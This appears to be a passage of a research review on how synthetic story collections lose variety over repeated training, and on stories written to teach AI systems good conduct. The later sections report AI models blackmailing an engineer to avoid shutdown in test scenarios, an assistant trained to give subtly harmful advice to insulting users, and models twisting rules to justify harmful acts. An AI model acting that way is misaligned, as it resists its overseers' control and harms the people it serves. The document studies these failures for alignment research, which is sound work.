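A developer who can't get enough human stories, or can't tell which ones are human, could choose synthetic stories more carefully or train the model to write more varied ones. Several such methods slow the loss of variety. Most still depend on human text and help a developer get more out of it. The rest draw on variety that some version of the model already has. No published study appears to have tested any of these methods on a collection of stories over several rounds of training.

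### A filter is also a preference

Developers usually improve a synthetic collection by having a model write more stories than they need and keeping the best. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach et al., 2024) analyses loops in which a model writes several candidates, a selector picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. If nothing else enters the training data, the average rating rises while the variance of the ratings falls to zero, and the model ends up producing only what the selector rates highest.

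Even a mild preference for reconciliations can make open endings rare within a few rounds. Suppose that 10% of a model's stories have open endings and the rest end in reconciliation. The model writes stories in pairs, and a selector keeps one from each pair to train the next model. When a pair contains one of each, the selector is twice as likely to keep the reconciliation. If each new model reproduces the proportions in its training stories, open endings fall to 7% after one round, 3.3% after three and 1.5% after five. If the selector always chose the reconciliation, an open ending would be kept only when both stories had one, and the share would fall to 1% after one round and 0.01% after two.

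*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies selectors whose tastes change along with the model. It proves that a training loop that uses only synthetic data settles only when everything left in it has the same rating. If the starting distribution and the preferences lean strongly enough towards one item, the share of everything else shrinks geometrically until only that item remains. But selection cannot favour one item over another when both have the same rating. A selector who cares only about endings would affect the share of stories told as committee minutes only if those stories also tended to end openly.

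A filter for good morals is a form of sharpening if it favours stories in which the right choice is clear. The story about the nurse who steals morphine might lose to one in which she confesses, even if the filter scores only how easy the lesson is to find and doesn't penalise moral complexity directly. A selector could favour divided characters instead, which would push their retention factor above 1. The developer would then have to stop favouring them before they crowded out other characters, and could use this method only for features that someone had thought to look for.

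Using selectors with different tastes weakens a shared preference without removing it. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adds random differences in taste to the theory and emphasizes the stabilizing role of a reference distribution mixed into the training data. In Ferbach and colleagues' analysis, this reference can be human data or the output of a fixed earlier model. In the two-candidate example, the retention factor of open endings approaches two thirds as they become rare. If a quarter of every collection were new human writing, a form with that factor would settle at half its original share, by the earlier formula for fresh human text.

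### Filtering out repetition

A filter could instead select for variety directly. *No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) scores a text by its entropy rate, a measure of how little it repeats itself, which a program can calculate without a language model. One reason to avoid a model comes from Yi and colleagues, whom Mitchell cites. They found that a training loop that relies on an outside verifier eventually moves towards that verifier's biased picture of the data, unless the verifier is perfect.

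At each word, the program finds the shortest phrase starting there that hasn't appeared earlier in the text. For a text of n words, the estimated entropy rate is log₂ n divided by the average length of these phrases. Mitchell uses the first 1,500 words. One varied essay about the kindness of strangers scored 4.72 bits per word, with phrases averaging about two words. A later essay on the same topic ended by repeating two paragraphs again and again. It scored 0.08, with phrases averaging about 130 words.

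Mitchell fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B over six rounds, each time continuing from the previous model. In every round, the model wrote 80 documents at a temperature of 1, divided equally among encyclopedic, scientific, conversational and creative writing. Half of them became training data. One version of the experiment chose this half at random, another took the documents about which the model's next-word predictions were most uncertain, and a third took those with the highest entropy rate. No human text entered the loop. The results after six rounds were as follows:

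| | Random choice | Model uncertainty | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rate (bits per word) | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word sequences, against random | – | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary, against random | – | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word sequences, against random | – | −3% | −19% |
| Overlap in wording between documents | 0.075 | 0.060 | 0.086 |

The small gains in the middle column's second, third and fourth rows could be due to chance. After one round of training, the model was about equally uncertain about every document, so this filter could barely distinguish between them. Filtering by entropy rate worked better and, according to a language model used as a judge, didn't make the documents less coherent. It slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it, and scores on a test of commonsense reasoning still fell from 73% to about 65% in all three versions.

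The last row of the table matters most for fiction. With the entropy filter, documents became less repetitive internally but slightly more like one another. A thousand stories about a lighthouse keeper could all score well because the filter examines each one separately. The filter's advantage in entropy rate was also smallest in creative writing.

The filter could even remove some unusual forms. Minutes repeat their headings and stock phrases, and a folk tale may repeat a whole episode three times, so both would tend to score lower than ordinary narration. To address similarity between documents, Mitchell suggests also removing near-duplicates first and favouring texts that differ from those of earlier rounds, but neither addition would supply a form the model had stopped writing.

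### Finding the human text in a mixed pool

Choosing surprising text works much better when the pool contains human writing. In *Learning by Surprise*, Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) measure "surplexity", the current model's perplexity on a document. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models of seven or eight billion parameters for ten rounds, using Wikipedia articles, BBC news and scientific abstracts. Each round used the 1,000 documents with the highest surplexity, whether human or synthetic.

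Selecting documents this way kept the model's wording about as varied as training on 1,000 random human documents did. It was better than the human baseline at stopping the model from putting nearly all its probability on a few words. But almost all the documents it selected were human-written, so the method found human text without labels rather than replacing it. This also explains why the similar filter in Mitchell's experiment failed, since that pool contained no human text.

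The surprise filter changes which human writing a model learns from. Fewer than 100 of the 1,000 documents in each round came from Wikipedia, because the models already predicted its articles well. With fiction, the filter would probably select experimental stories over conventional ones, which could help keep rare forms in the training data, but it might also select garbled text. A developer would need to check that the selected stories make sense, and that check could favor conventional ones again.

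*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* selects training text more directly, using a detector that estimates the probability that each text is machine-written. Texts that look human are more likely to enter the training set, and the same text can be drawn up to ten times. The experiments used GPT-2 and a small model called SmolLM2 on Wikipedia text, and in the main condition half the pool was human-written. Over nine rounds, ordinary training on the pool made both models worse. Weighted sampling prevented the decline and gave better results than training on the human half alone, so some of the synthetic text was useful.

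Perplexity after the last round was 1.5% to 26% lower than with ordinary training, depending on the model, the sampling method and the mixture. The detector classified 95% of texts correctly when they resembled its training data, but 86% when the subjects and the generating model were new.

If weighting raised the effective human share from 50% to 80%, a form with a retention factor of 0.4 would settle at 87% of its original share instead of 62%. This gain would require no additional human stories, but it depends on a detector that works on fiction and doesn't mistake unusual human stories for machine-written ones.

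### Ignoring what the model already expects

*ForTIFAI* changes the training loss instead. Because a model gives higher probabilities to words in its own output than to words in unfamiliar text, the method uses a truncated cross-entropy loss that ignores any word the model already rates above a probability threshold, usually 0.9. Training then concentrates on less predictable words, which are more likely to be written by people or to come from the tail of the distribution.

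Truncated loss could protect a rare opening. As a simplified example, suppose that 99% of stories begin with "Once" and 1% with "Minutes". Ordinary training would move the model towards those shares. With truncated loss, the stories that begin with "Once" stop affecting the choice of opening whenever the model gives "Once" a probability above 90%, but the others still count. The probabilities would therefore settle near 90% and 10%, which makes the rare opening ten times too common. If no story in the collection began with "Minutes", nothing would raise its probability. The threshold also needs care, because in the paper's bell-curve example, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, while 0.80 could make the variance grow without limit.

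The main experiments used versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters. Each of the six stages included new human text, although its share fell. With ordinary loss, Llama's accuracy on a test of facts from the first part of the training data fell below 75% between the first and second rounds of regeneration; with truncated loss, this took about three rounds. The paper describes this improvement as 2.3 times in one place and 1.7 times in another.

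Truncated loss had a smaller advantage on broader tests. After the last stage, Llama's average score on the Wikipedia version of the experiment was 61.1% with truncated loss and 59.4% with ordinary loss. Truncated loss also scored higher when all the training text was human-written (67.8% versus 65.9%), so part of its benefit may be unrelated to synthetic data. None of the tests measured variety in fiction.

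### Borrowing variety from the base model

Post-training removes much of a model's variety, but the base version may still have it. *CreativeInstruct* teaches an assistant to imitate its own base model at certain points in a text. A program creates the training examples by switching between the two models as they write. The base model chooses most words where many continuations are plausible, and the assistant chooses punctuation and the more predictable words. Markers show which passages came from the base model. After training on these examples, the assistant inserts the markers itself and no longer needs the base model.

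To measure plot variety, a language model reduces each story to a network of characters, places and events, and estimates how many changes would turn one network into another. Scores run from 0 for identical structures towards 1 for completely different ones. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.366 to 0.545, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 0.442 to 0.523. The score of Qwen3 32B, one of the two largest models tested, rose only from 0.466 to 0.478. Qwen3 32B had no public base version, so its training examples came from an older model.

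Human judges compared sets of five very short stories and judged the newly trained Llama model's set more creative than the original model's in 70.3% of cases. They judged it more diverse in 57.4% of cases, but with 50 prompts this difference was not statistically significant. The new model's stories followed the prompt less closely, scoring 3.39 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.99 for the original's.

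The method uses no new human fiction. Its variety comes from the human text the base model was trained on, so a base model from before the loop began would be worth keeping. If developers replaced it with one trained mostly on synthetic stories, the method would have less variety to draw on.

### Human fiction first, then rewards for variety

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) combines human writing with rewards. Its method, DivLM, first trains a base model on 18 million tokens of novels and stories from two book collections, Project Gutenberg and BookCorpus. It then restores the ability to follow instructions by adding back 60% of the difference in parameters between the original assistant and its base model.

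In the second phase, the model writes ten stories for each of 3,000 prompts. It earns a reward when the ten are spread evenly across nine genres, three tones and three styles, and use different names. Stories must first pass basic checks, such as following the prompt and coming to an end. A language model assigns the categories, and its labels matched people's about 90% of the time.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B on 100 new prompts show what each phase contributes. The first measure is the average diversity reward, from 0 to 1, and the second is how much the stories for a prompt differ in meaning.

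| | Diversity reward | Distance in meaning | Complete stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.378 | 0.125 | 73% |
| Rewards only | 0.447 | 0.167 | 99% |
| Human fiction only | 0.570 | 0.174 | 11% |
| Human fiction, then rewards | 0.705 | 0.226 | 99% |

Human-written stories for the same prompts had an average distance of 0.297, so the full method reached 76% of the human level, up from 42%. Gemma 2 9B rose from 42% to 60% of the human level. Training with rewards alone raised Llama's diversity reward by 18%, while the full method raised it by 87%. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that the human fiction widens the range of stories the rewards can reinforce. Most stories had no proper ending after the first phase, so the rewards were needed too.

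People who rated sets of five stories gave DivLM 3.87 out of 5 for diversity, while two earlier training methods got 2.95 and 2.82. The raters did not compare DivLM's stories with human stories or with the original assistant's.

A reward improves the features it measures but can harm others. When the researchers rewarded distance in meaning instead, that distance rose to 0.230, but the reward score for variety of style fell below the original assistant's. DivLM doesn't reward moral ambiguity or unusual narrative forms, so it could produce stories in nine genres that all teach the same lesson. Rewarding an even spread is also different from preserving the proportions found in human writing. A reward based on ten stories at a time can't measure whether a form appears once in 1,000 stories or once in 100,000.

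### Matching a human collection

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* argues that ordinary fine-tuning can restore variety, given enough data from the population a model should imitate. It measures the probability that two responses to the same prompt match, then divides the model's probability by the human probability. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it offers half as many effective choices.

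The paper tested four models with two to four billion parameters on three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of them had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 human answers, all four came within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer answers could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model started near that level, but early training on one survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before it fell again. The results for computer programs also moved towards the human level, some from above and some from below.

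The paper proves that the gap between the two matching probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is how much a model's cross-entropy loss exceeds that of a perfect model of the target. A model that learns human stories well enough must therefore be about as varied as human writing by this measure. But like the earlier measure based on pairs of stories, it barely changes when rare forms disappear. Losing a form found in one story in 1,000 would raise the ratio by at most about 0.2%.

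Survey answers are also much simpler than stories, so 3,000 answers are a poor guide to how many stories a developer would need. And the method copies whatever collection it is given, so a model fine-tuned on uniform synthetic stories would move towards their lack of variety just as reliably.

### Restoring a form or recovering it

If a model can still write a form but rarely does, as with the faces without glasses, selection and rewards can restore the form because the model's output still includes examples of it. For instance, if the form appears once in 10,000 stories, a developer can get about 12 examples by generating 120,000 stories and searching them, or can ask the model for the form by name.

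Once a model has lost the form, searching the model's output for it no longer works. A pass through DivLM's training prompts produces 30,000 stories. A form that appears once in 1,000 stories would turn up about 30 times, but one that appears once in a million would have only a 3% chance of turning up at all. A reward can't reinforce a story the model never generated. Recovering the form would require human examples, an older model that can still produce it, or a description detailed enough for the current model to construct it from other things it has learned.

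If stories keep only the surface of a form, such as the headings of meeting minutes, an automatic filter may still accept them as training data for the next model. Editors should therefore compare the restored stories with human examples before using them.

### What a test on stories would have to show

The experiments with several rounds used little or no fiction, and the experiments on fiction had no repeated rounds:

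| Method | Human text it relies on | Rounds or stages | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-rate filter | none after the original model's training | 6 | four kinds of text, including creative writing |
| Surprise-based selection | human documents in the pool | 10 | Wikipedia, news, abstracts |
| Detector weighting | human documents in the pool | 9 | Wikipedia |
| Truncated cross-entropy | new text at each stage | 6 | mainly Wikipedia, reasoning and mathematics |
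| *CreativeInstruct* | none beyond the base model's original training | 1 | stories |
| DivLM | 18 million tokens of books | 1 | stories |
| Matching a target | examples from the target population | 1 | survey answers, computer programs |

Mitchell's experiment comes closest, but it had only 20 creative texts per round and didn't measure their plots.

A useful test would measure how much human writing a method can replace. Under the earlier formula, with 10% fresh human text and a retention factor of 0.4, a rare form settles at 16% of its original share. If diversity training raised the factor to 0.64, the form would settle at 24%, the same level the old method would reach with about 16% human text. Raising the factor to 0.9 would have the same effect as raising the human share to 40%. Without any human text, however, a form with a factor even slightly below 1 keeps shrinking, so a complete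 substitute would need a factor of at least 1 for every form worth keeping.

To test whether selection or diversity training can replace human writing, researchers could repeatedly train models on machine-written stories, with and without the method, while varying the proportion of human writing. The training sets would need to be the same size, because a filter that discards half the stories also speeds up drift by shrinking the set. Researchers should also use both prompts that specify a story's form and prompts that leave it open.

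A method that rewards nine genres will probably preserve those nine. To stand in for human writing, it would also have to preserve kinds of story that its designers didn't think to list, so the most important measurements would be of forms and dilemmas that the filter or reward doesn't cover.

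## What does this mean for stories written to teach AI systems good conduct?

Some developers now train their models on generated stories and articles in which an AI character behaves well. They want to change how the model acts, so a collection without rare forms or hard dilemmas might still work, but it might give the model little guidance in situations unlike those in the stories. Published studies of the practice measure conduct after training on a single collection, and provide little evidence about how variety in the stories affects it.

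### Why Anthropic trains Claude on stories

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented workplace scenarios, with some blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace this behaviour in Claude mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while the tests had the model work as an agent, reading email and using tools. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, many of them science-fiction villains. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

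Their remedy was to supply stories with better AI characters. In the first experiment, they had a base model write the stories. Its prompt contained Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, and then introduced a story about a superintelligent AI that lives up to it. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model that had not been trained on the stories, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other behaviours tested.

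A later experiment added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to a set of documents about the constitution. Many of the stories narrated an AI's thoughts as it set a boundary or stayed calm under criticism in a difficult but ordinary conversation. Adding the stories reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the documents alone. In another result, a large set of constitution documents with an emphasis on positive stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were only part of that set, so we can't attribute the whole drop to them.

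Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure what makes the stories work. They believe portraying psychological health matters, but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough. They don't report comparing a varied collection of stories with a uniform one of the same size.

### From a list of types to a finished document

Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to generate one of their document sets, which imitates web text and includes some fiction. Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. It then split these into several thousand subtypes, including a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. For each subtype, Claude drafted documents, sometimes several in one session so that it could make each different from the last. A new instance of Claude then checked each draft against the constitution and rewrote it. The researchers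 scored the resulting documents for consistency with the constitution and kept only those that scored well.

The drafting instructions ban the names Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah and Emily. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had the same problem with overused names. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* reports that "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in Apollo's synthetic documents. In response, Apollo wrote a list of things to avoid and put randomly generated names into the prompts. Random names are probably the better remedy, since Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that banning the names a model overused led it to overuse others.

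Another instruction bans any example of Claude or another real model acting against the constitution, because Claude could learn to act that way. The instructions still call for some documents that are neutral about the constitution or critical of it, and according to the rewriting prompt, the constitution leaves room for ambiguous situations. The pipeline therefore permits hard cases, but it doesn't reserve any share of the collection for them.

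### How far the effect spreads

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training data consisted of synthetic documents in which AIs behave well in high-stakes situations. Another model's data included documents about AIs behaving badly. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

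| Training data | Bad choices, scenarios used for the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| With well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit persisted after post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the third model chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the first. Adding the documents only during midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, gave most of the improvement.

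Six models wrote these documents as news articles, lectures, science fiction and other genres, but each scenario had about 2,800 documents in which the AI made the same good choice. The result is some evidence that uniform outcomes can teach conduct that carries over to new scenarios. But the new scenarios also offered two options, and choosing between them is easier than working out what to do in an open-ended situation.

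In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported weaker results with the same documents. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs. It then trained both to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. The first copy did better on the questions from Tice and colleagues, as expected. But the two scored about the same on most chat tests, and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, neither differed significantly on average from a copy trained on neither set of documents.

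On one benchmark of difficult trade-offs and morally ambiguous situations, the copy trained on stories about badly behaved AIs did better than the copy trained on stories about good ones. OpenAI has no good explanation, but suggests that reading about failures may make them more salient and so help later training. A single benchmark is weak evidence for including misbehaving AIs in a collection, but it does suggest that good examples alone may not be the best preparation for ambiguous cases.

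### When the practice becomes a loop

Losses can't build up when one model writes stories for only one successor. But Anthropic's practice could become a loop if it generates new stories for each model, because a model trained on one collection would then write the next. Anthropic has used these techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and it used "the frontier model at the time" to generate the prompts for a related set of advice conversations. Kutasov and colleagues don't say how often Anthropic replaces its stories or whether it keeps the old ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets the standard for the stories, is also partly machine-made, as it lists several Claude models among its contributors.

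The loop would be much weaker than those in experiments on recursive training, because 30 million tokens of stories would be only two millionths of a training set the size of Llama 3's. Each new assistant would probably write in similar ways, so successive collections could all be narrow without getting progressively narrower.

A model could inherit more from earlier machine-written stories in this genre than in fiction generally. Human writers have published relatively few stories in which an AI faces a hard choice and acts well, so an earlier synthetic collection might supply a large share of those in the next model's training data. If every story in that collection ended with the AI explaining itself and everyone agreeing, the next model would have few other endings to imitate.

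### Which steps narrow the collection

Stories written by an assistant model are less varied from the start, because post-training has already reduced the variety of what the model writes. The base model in Anthropic's first experiment was probably a better choice for variety, although every story there began from the same prompt, with only the title and length changing. Kutasov and colleagues report no direct comparison of base-written and assistant-written stories, so nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a model trained on the more varied stories would behave any worse.

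The list of document types counteracts sharpening because it gives each type a place, even if the model would rarely choose that type unprompted. But the model also writes the list, so it may leave rare types out. Suppose it drew 100 types at random in proportion to how common they are. A type found in one story in 1,000 would make the list about 10% of the time, and would then receive about 1% of the collection, ten times its natural share. If every new model wrote its own list, rare types could disappear from it. A developer would protect them by reusing the same list and letting people add to it.

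Rewriting probably narrows the stories more than any other step, since it pushes every document towards the same standard and can act like the attractors in rewriting chains. It is also the hardest step to give up. In Anthropic's advice conversations, skipping the final rewrite of the responses raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. A compromise, which nobody appears to have tested, would be to rewrite only the AI character's actions and reasons and leave the form, the ending and the human characters alone.

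Scoring every story against one document, such as a constitution, filters the stories and can make them less diverse. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) argues from theory that repeated retraining can preserve diversity if several different preferences guide the selection. Since a constitution contains many values, one scorer could judge stories by honesty and another by respect for people's autonomy. Using separate scorers would help less if they all favored stories that display a value clearly, because ambiguous stories would then get lower scores from every scorer.

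Some repetition is invisible in any single document. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a plot that kept recurring in documents generated while training Gemini 3 Flash, in which a character criticises Gemini, then has an epiphany that Gemini was right. To find such patterns, the researchers had a model list recurring features in batches of text, merged the features that turned up in more than one batch, and counted each of them in a larger sample. This method can detect features that are too common, but not kinds of story that are missing.

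People can overlook patterns too. The writer Gwern read many of the entries in a contest for machine-written stories as allegories about powerless AIs that deserve more autonomy, and said most judges had missed this (quoted by the Hacker News user networked in *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*). This is one reader's interpretation, but a collection meant to teach an AI to accept human oversight could carry a similar message unnoticed.

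Human stories and archived collections would preserve more of the rare material in the tail of the distribution. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that models might come to distrust developers who feed them fabricated documents. A commenter on the post asks about giving real documents more weight instead, but suspects that too few suitable ones exist. Fiction about people might fill part of the gap, because stories without any AI characters can also change how an assistant behaves.

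### The case for uniform good conduct

The best evidence that human characters can influence an assistant is also a strong argument for strict control of the stories. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 synthetic stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of them, or 1.7%, a helpful character gave subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. A rare kind of story can therefore have a large effect on an assistant, including a harmful one.

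*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that good conduct can be just as fragile later in training. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching fictional trading ships, then fine-tuned it on examples in which following the charter also made the most money. In a test where the charter conflicted with profit, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The contradictory examples were not stories, but the result gives developers a reason to avoid training examples that contradict each other.

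Repetition may also work better than variety. *Special Persona Training* tentatively reports that 40,000 stories about benevolent beings, each about 10,000 words long and with varied settings, narrative forms and roles, seemed less effective than dense, repetitive text stating that such beings are always good. It also reports that models had trouble writing stories against racism or about averting the end of humanity, because the obvious plots needed a racist or someone trying to destroy the world.

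### The case for hard and unresolved stories

Amanda Askell, the primary author of Claude's constitution, told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that its purpose is to help Claude "use good judgment in difficult cases". Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, argues that no set of stories can anticipate every situation, so the aim has to be a moral compass that works in new ones. If that is the goal, a model needs practice with cases where the right choice is unclear.

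Anthropic's experiments offer some support. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included careful reasoning about values, it fell to about 3%. They also tried conversations in which an AI helps a user think through an ethically ambiguous choice. Three million tokens of these did as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. This is evidence for including reasoning and unfamiliar situations in chat training, but only indirect evidence for moral variety in fiction.

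*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also found that giving reasons helps. The researchers trained models on documents about a set of rules and then on examples of following them. When the documents gave only the bare rules, one model twisted them to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. The figure was 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with an explanation of the values behind each rule. Stories can include such explanations naturally, provided that the AI has a real conflict to reason about.

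Reasons may not be enough for kinds of cases that training never demonstrates. In another experiment, Baines and colleagues trained models on documents about all seven rules of the charter, but demonstrated only five in fine-tuning. On the other two rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone applying them. By analogy, a story collection that never shows an AI choosing between keeping a friend's secret and protecting a stranger may teach little about that conflict.

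Uniform examples can also teach the wrong lesson. Google DeepMind trained Gemini on examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear, and the model began asking all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Stories in which an AI character always defers to a supervisor, and deferring is always right, could teach a model to defer when it should object.

Teaching good conduct sometimes calls for unusual kinds of stories. *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment* suggests including very long stories in which the AI never betrays anyone, despite obvious chances to. A short story that ends happily leaves open the possibility that the AI was waiting for a better moment to betray someone.

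Writers can resolve much of this disagreement by choosing a character's conduct separately from its situation. The evidence for uniformity is about what an admired character does, while the evidence for variety is mostly about the problems it faces and the reasons it gives. The AI could be honest in every story and still have to choose between a patient's privacy and her brother's safety, and the story could leave readers unsure whether it chose well. The nurse who steals morphine could appear as someone the AI is trying to help.

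The nurse would still carry some risk. The assistant in *Story Imprinting* adopted traits more often from characters who resembled it, so a kind and capable character who does wrong is a riskier example than a dismissive one. Morally divided characters are often kind and capable. A developer might therefore want more stories in which such a character's wrongdoing has visible bad consequences, though the study did not test whether this would stop the trait from spreading.

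Uniform conduct also has no clear meaning in a dilemma where thoughtful people disagree about what the AI should do. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models match people's moral judgments when most people agree, but draw on a narrower set of values than people do when opinion is divided. Stories written by such models are therefore likely to vary least on contested dilemmas, where readers would expect the most variety.

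### A test over successive collections

No published study appears to have measured moral variety over successive collections of this kind. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) comes fairly close. It tracks social biases as language models are retrained on synthetic biographies, but bias is a different property from moral variety.

A feasible test could use an open base model with public post-training data. An assistant made from it would write 12,000 stories with a pipeline like Anthropic's. A fresh copy of the base model would train on them, go through the same post-training, and write the next 12,000. After five rounds, researchers would compare several versions of the loop:

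| Version | Stories each new model trains on |
|---|---|
| Replacement | the latest 12,000 |
| Accumulation | every collection so far |
| Some human text | the latest collection, with 10% replaced by new human stories |
| More human text | the same, with 50% replaced |
| No inheritance | none |

The last version is the baseline. If its collections are as narrow as the others, the assistant's habits are the cause and repeated training adds nothing. The 10% figure comes from *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), where that share of real text largely preserved diversity in a small model retrained on encyclopedia articles. The test also needs the 50% version because the earlier formula for human share predicts that 10% would leave a strongly under-produced form at 16% of its natural frequency.

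With three runs of each version, the models would train on about 2.7 billion tokens of stories in total. A well-funded group could afford this, since Baines and colleagues used up to a billion tokens of midtraining data. The accumulation models would train on more text than the others, so the researchers should repeat that version with a random sample of the pool the same size as one collection.

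They would measure how much readers disagree about the stories, how many endings are unresolved, and how many distinct dilemmas the stories contain. They would also test the models' conduct on kinds of dilemma left out of the training stories. They would choose these kinds before the first round and remove every story about them from all the collections, including the human ones. Half the test dilemmas should be ones nearly everyone agrees on, and half should be contested. The dataset behind *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* could supply both, because it pairs real dilemmas with people's judgments.

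On the agreed cases, the researchers would measure how often the model's choice matches the human one. On the contested cases, they would measure how often the model recognises the main considerations on each side. They would need about 550 cases of each type to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 62%, and more if separate runs differ a lot. Some cases should involve long conversations or agent tasks, where OpenAI found that the effect of its documents faded.

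If the stories became more alike but conduct did not get worse on either type of case, developers could reasonably accept the uniformity. If conduct got worse only on the contested cases, the main suspected cause would be the loss of hard stories. The researchers could check by putting about 200 of them back into the last collection and retraining. That is 1.7% of 12,000, and in *Story Imprinting* the same proportion of bad examples was enough to change the assistant.
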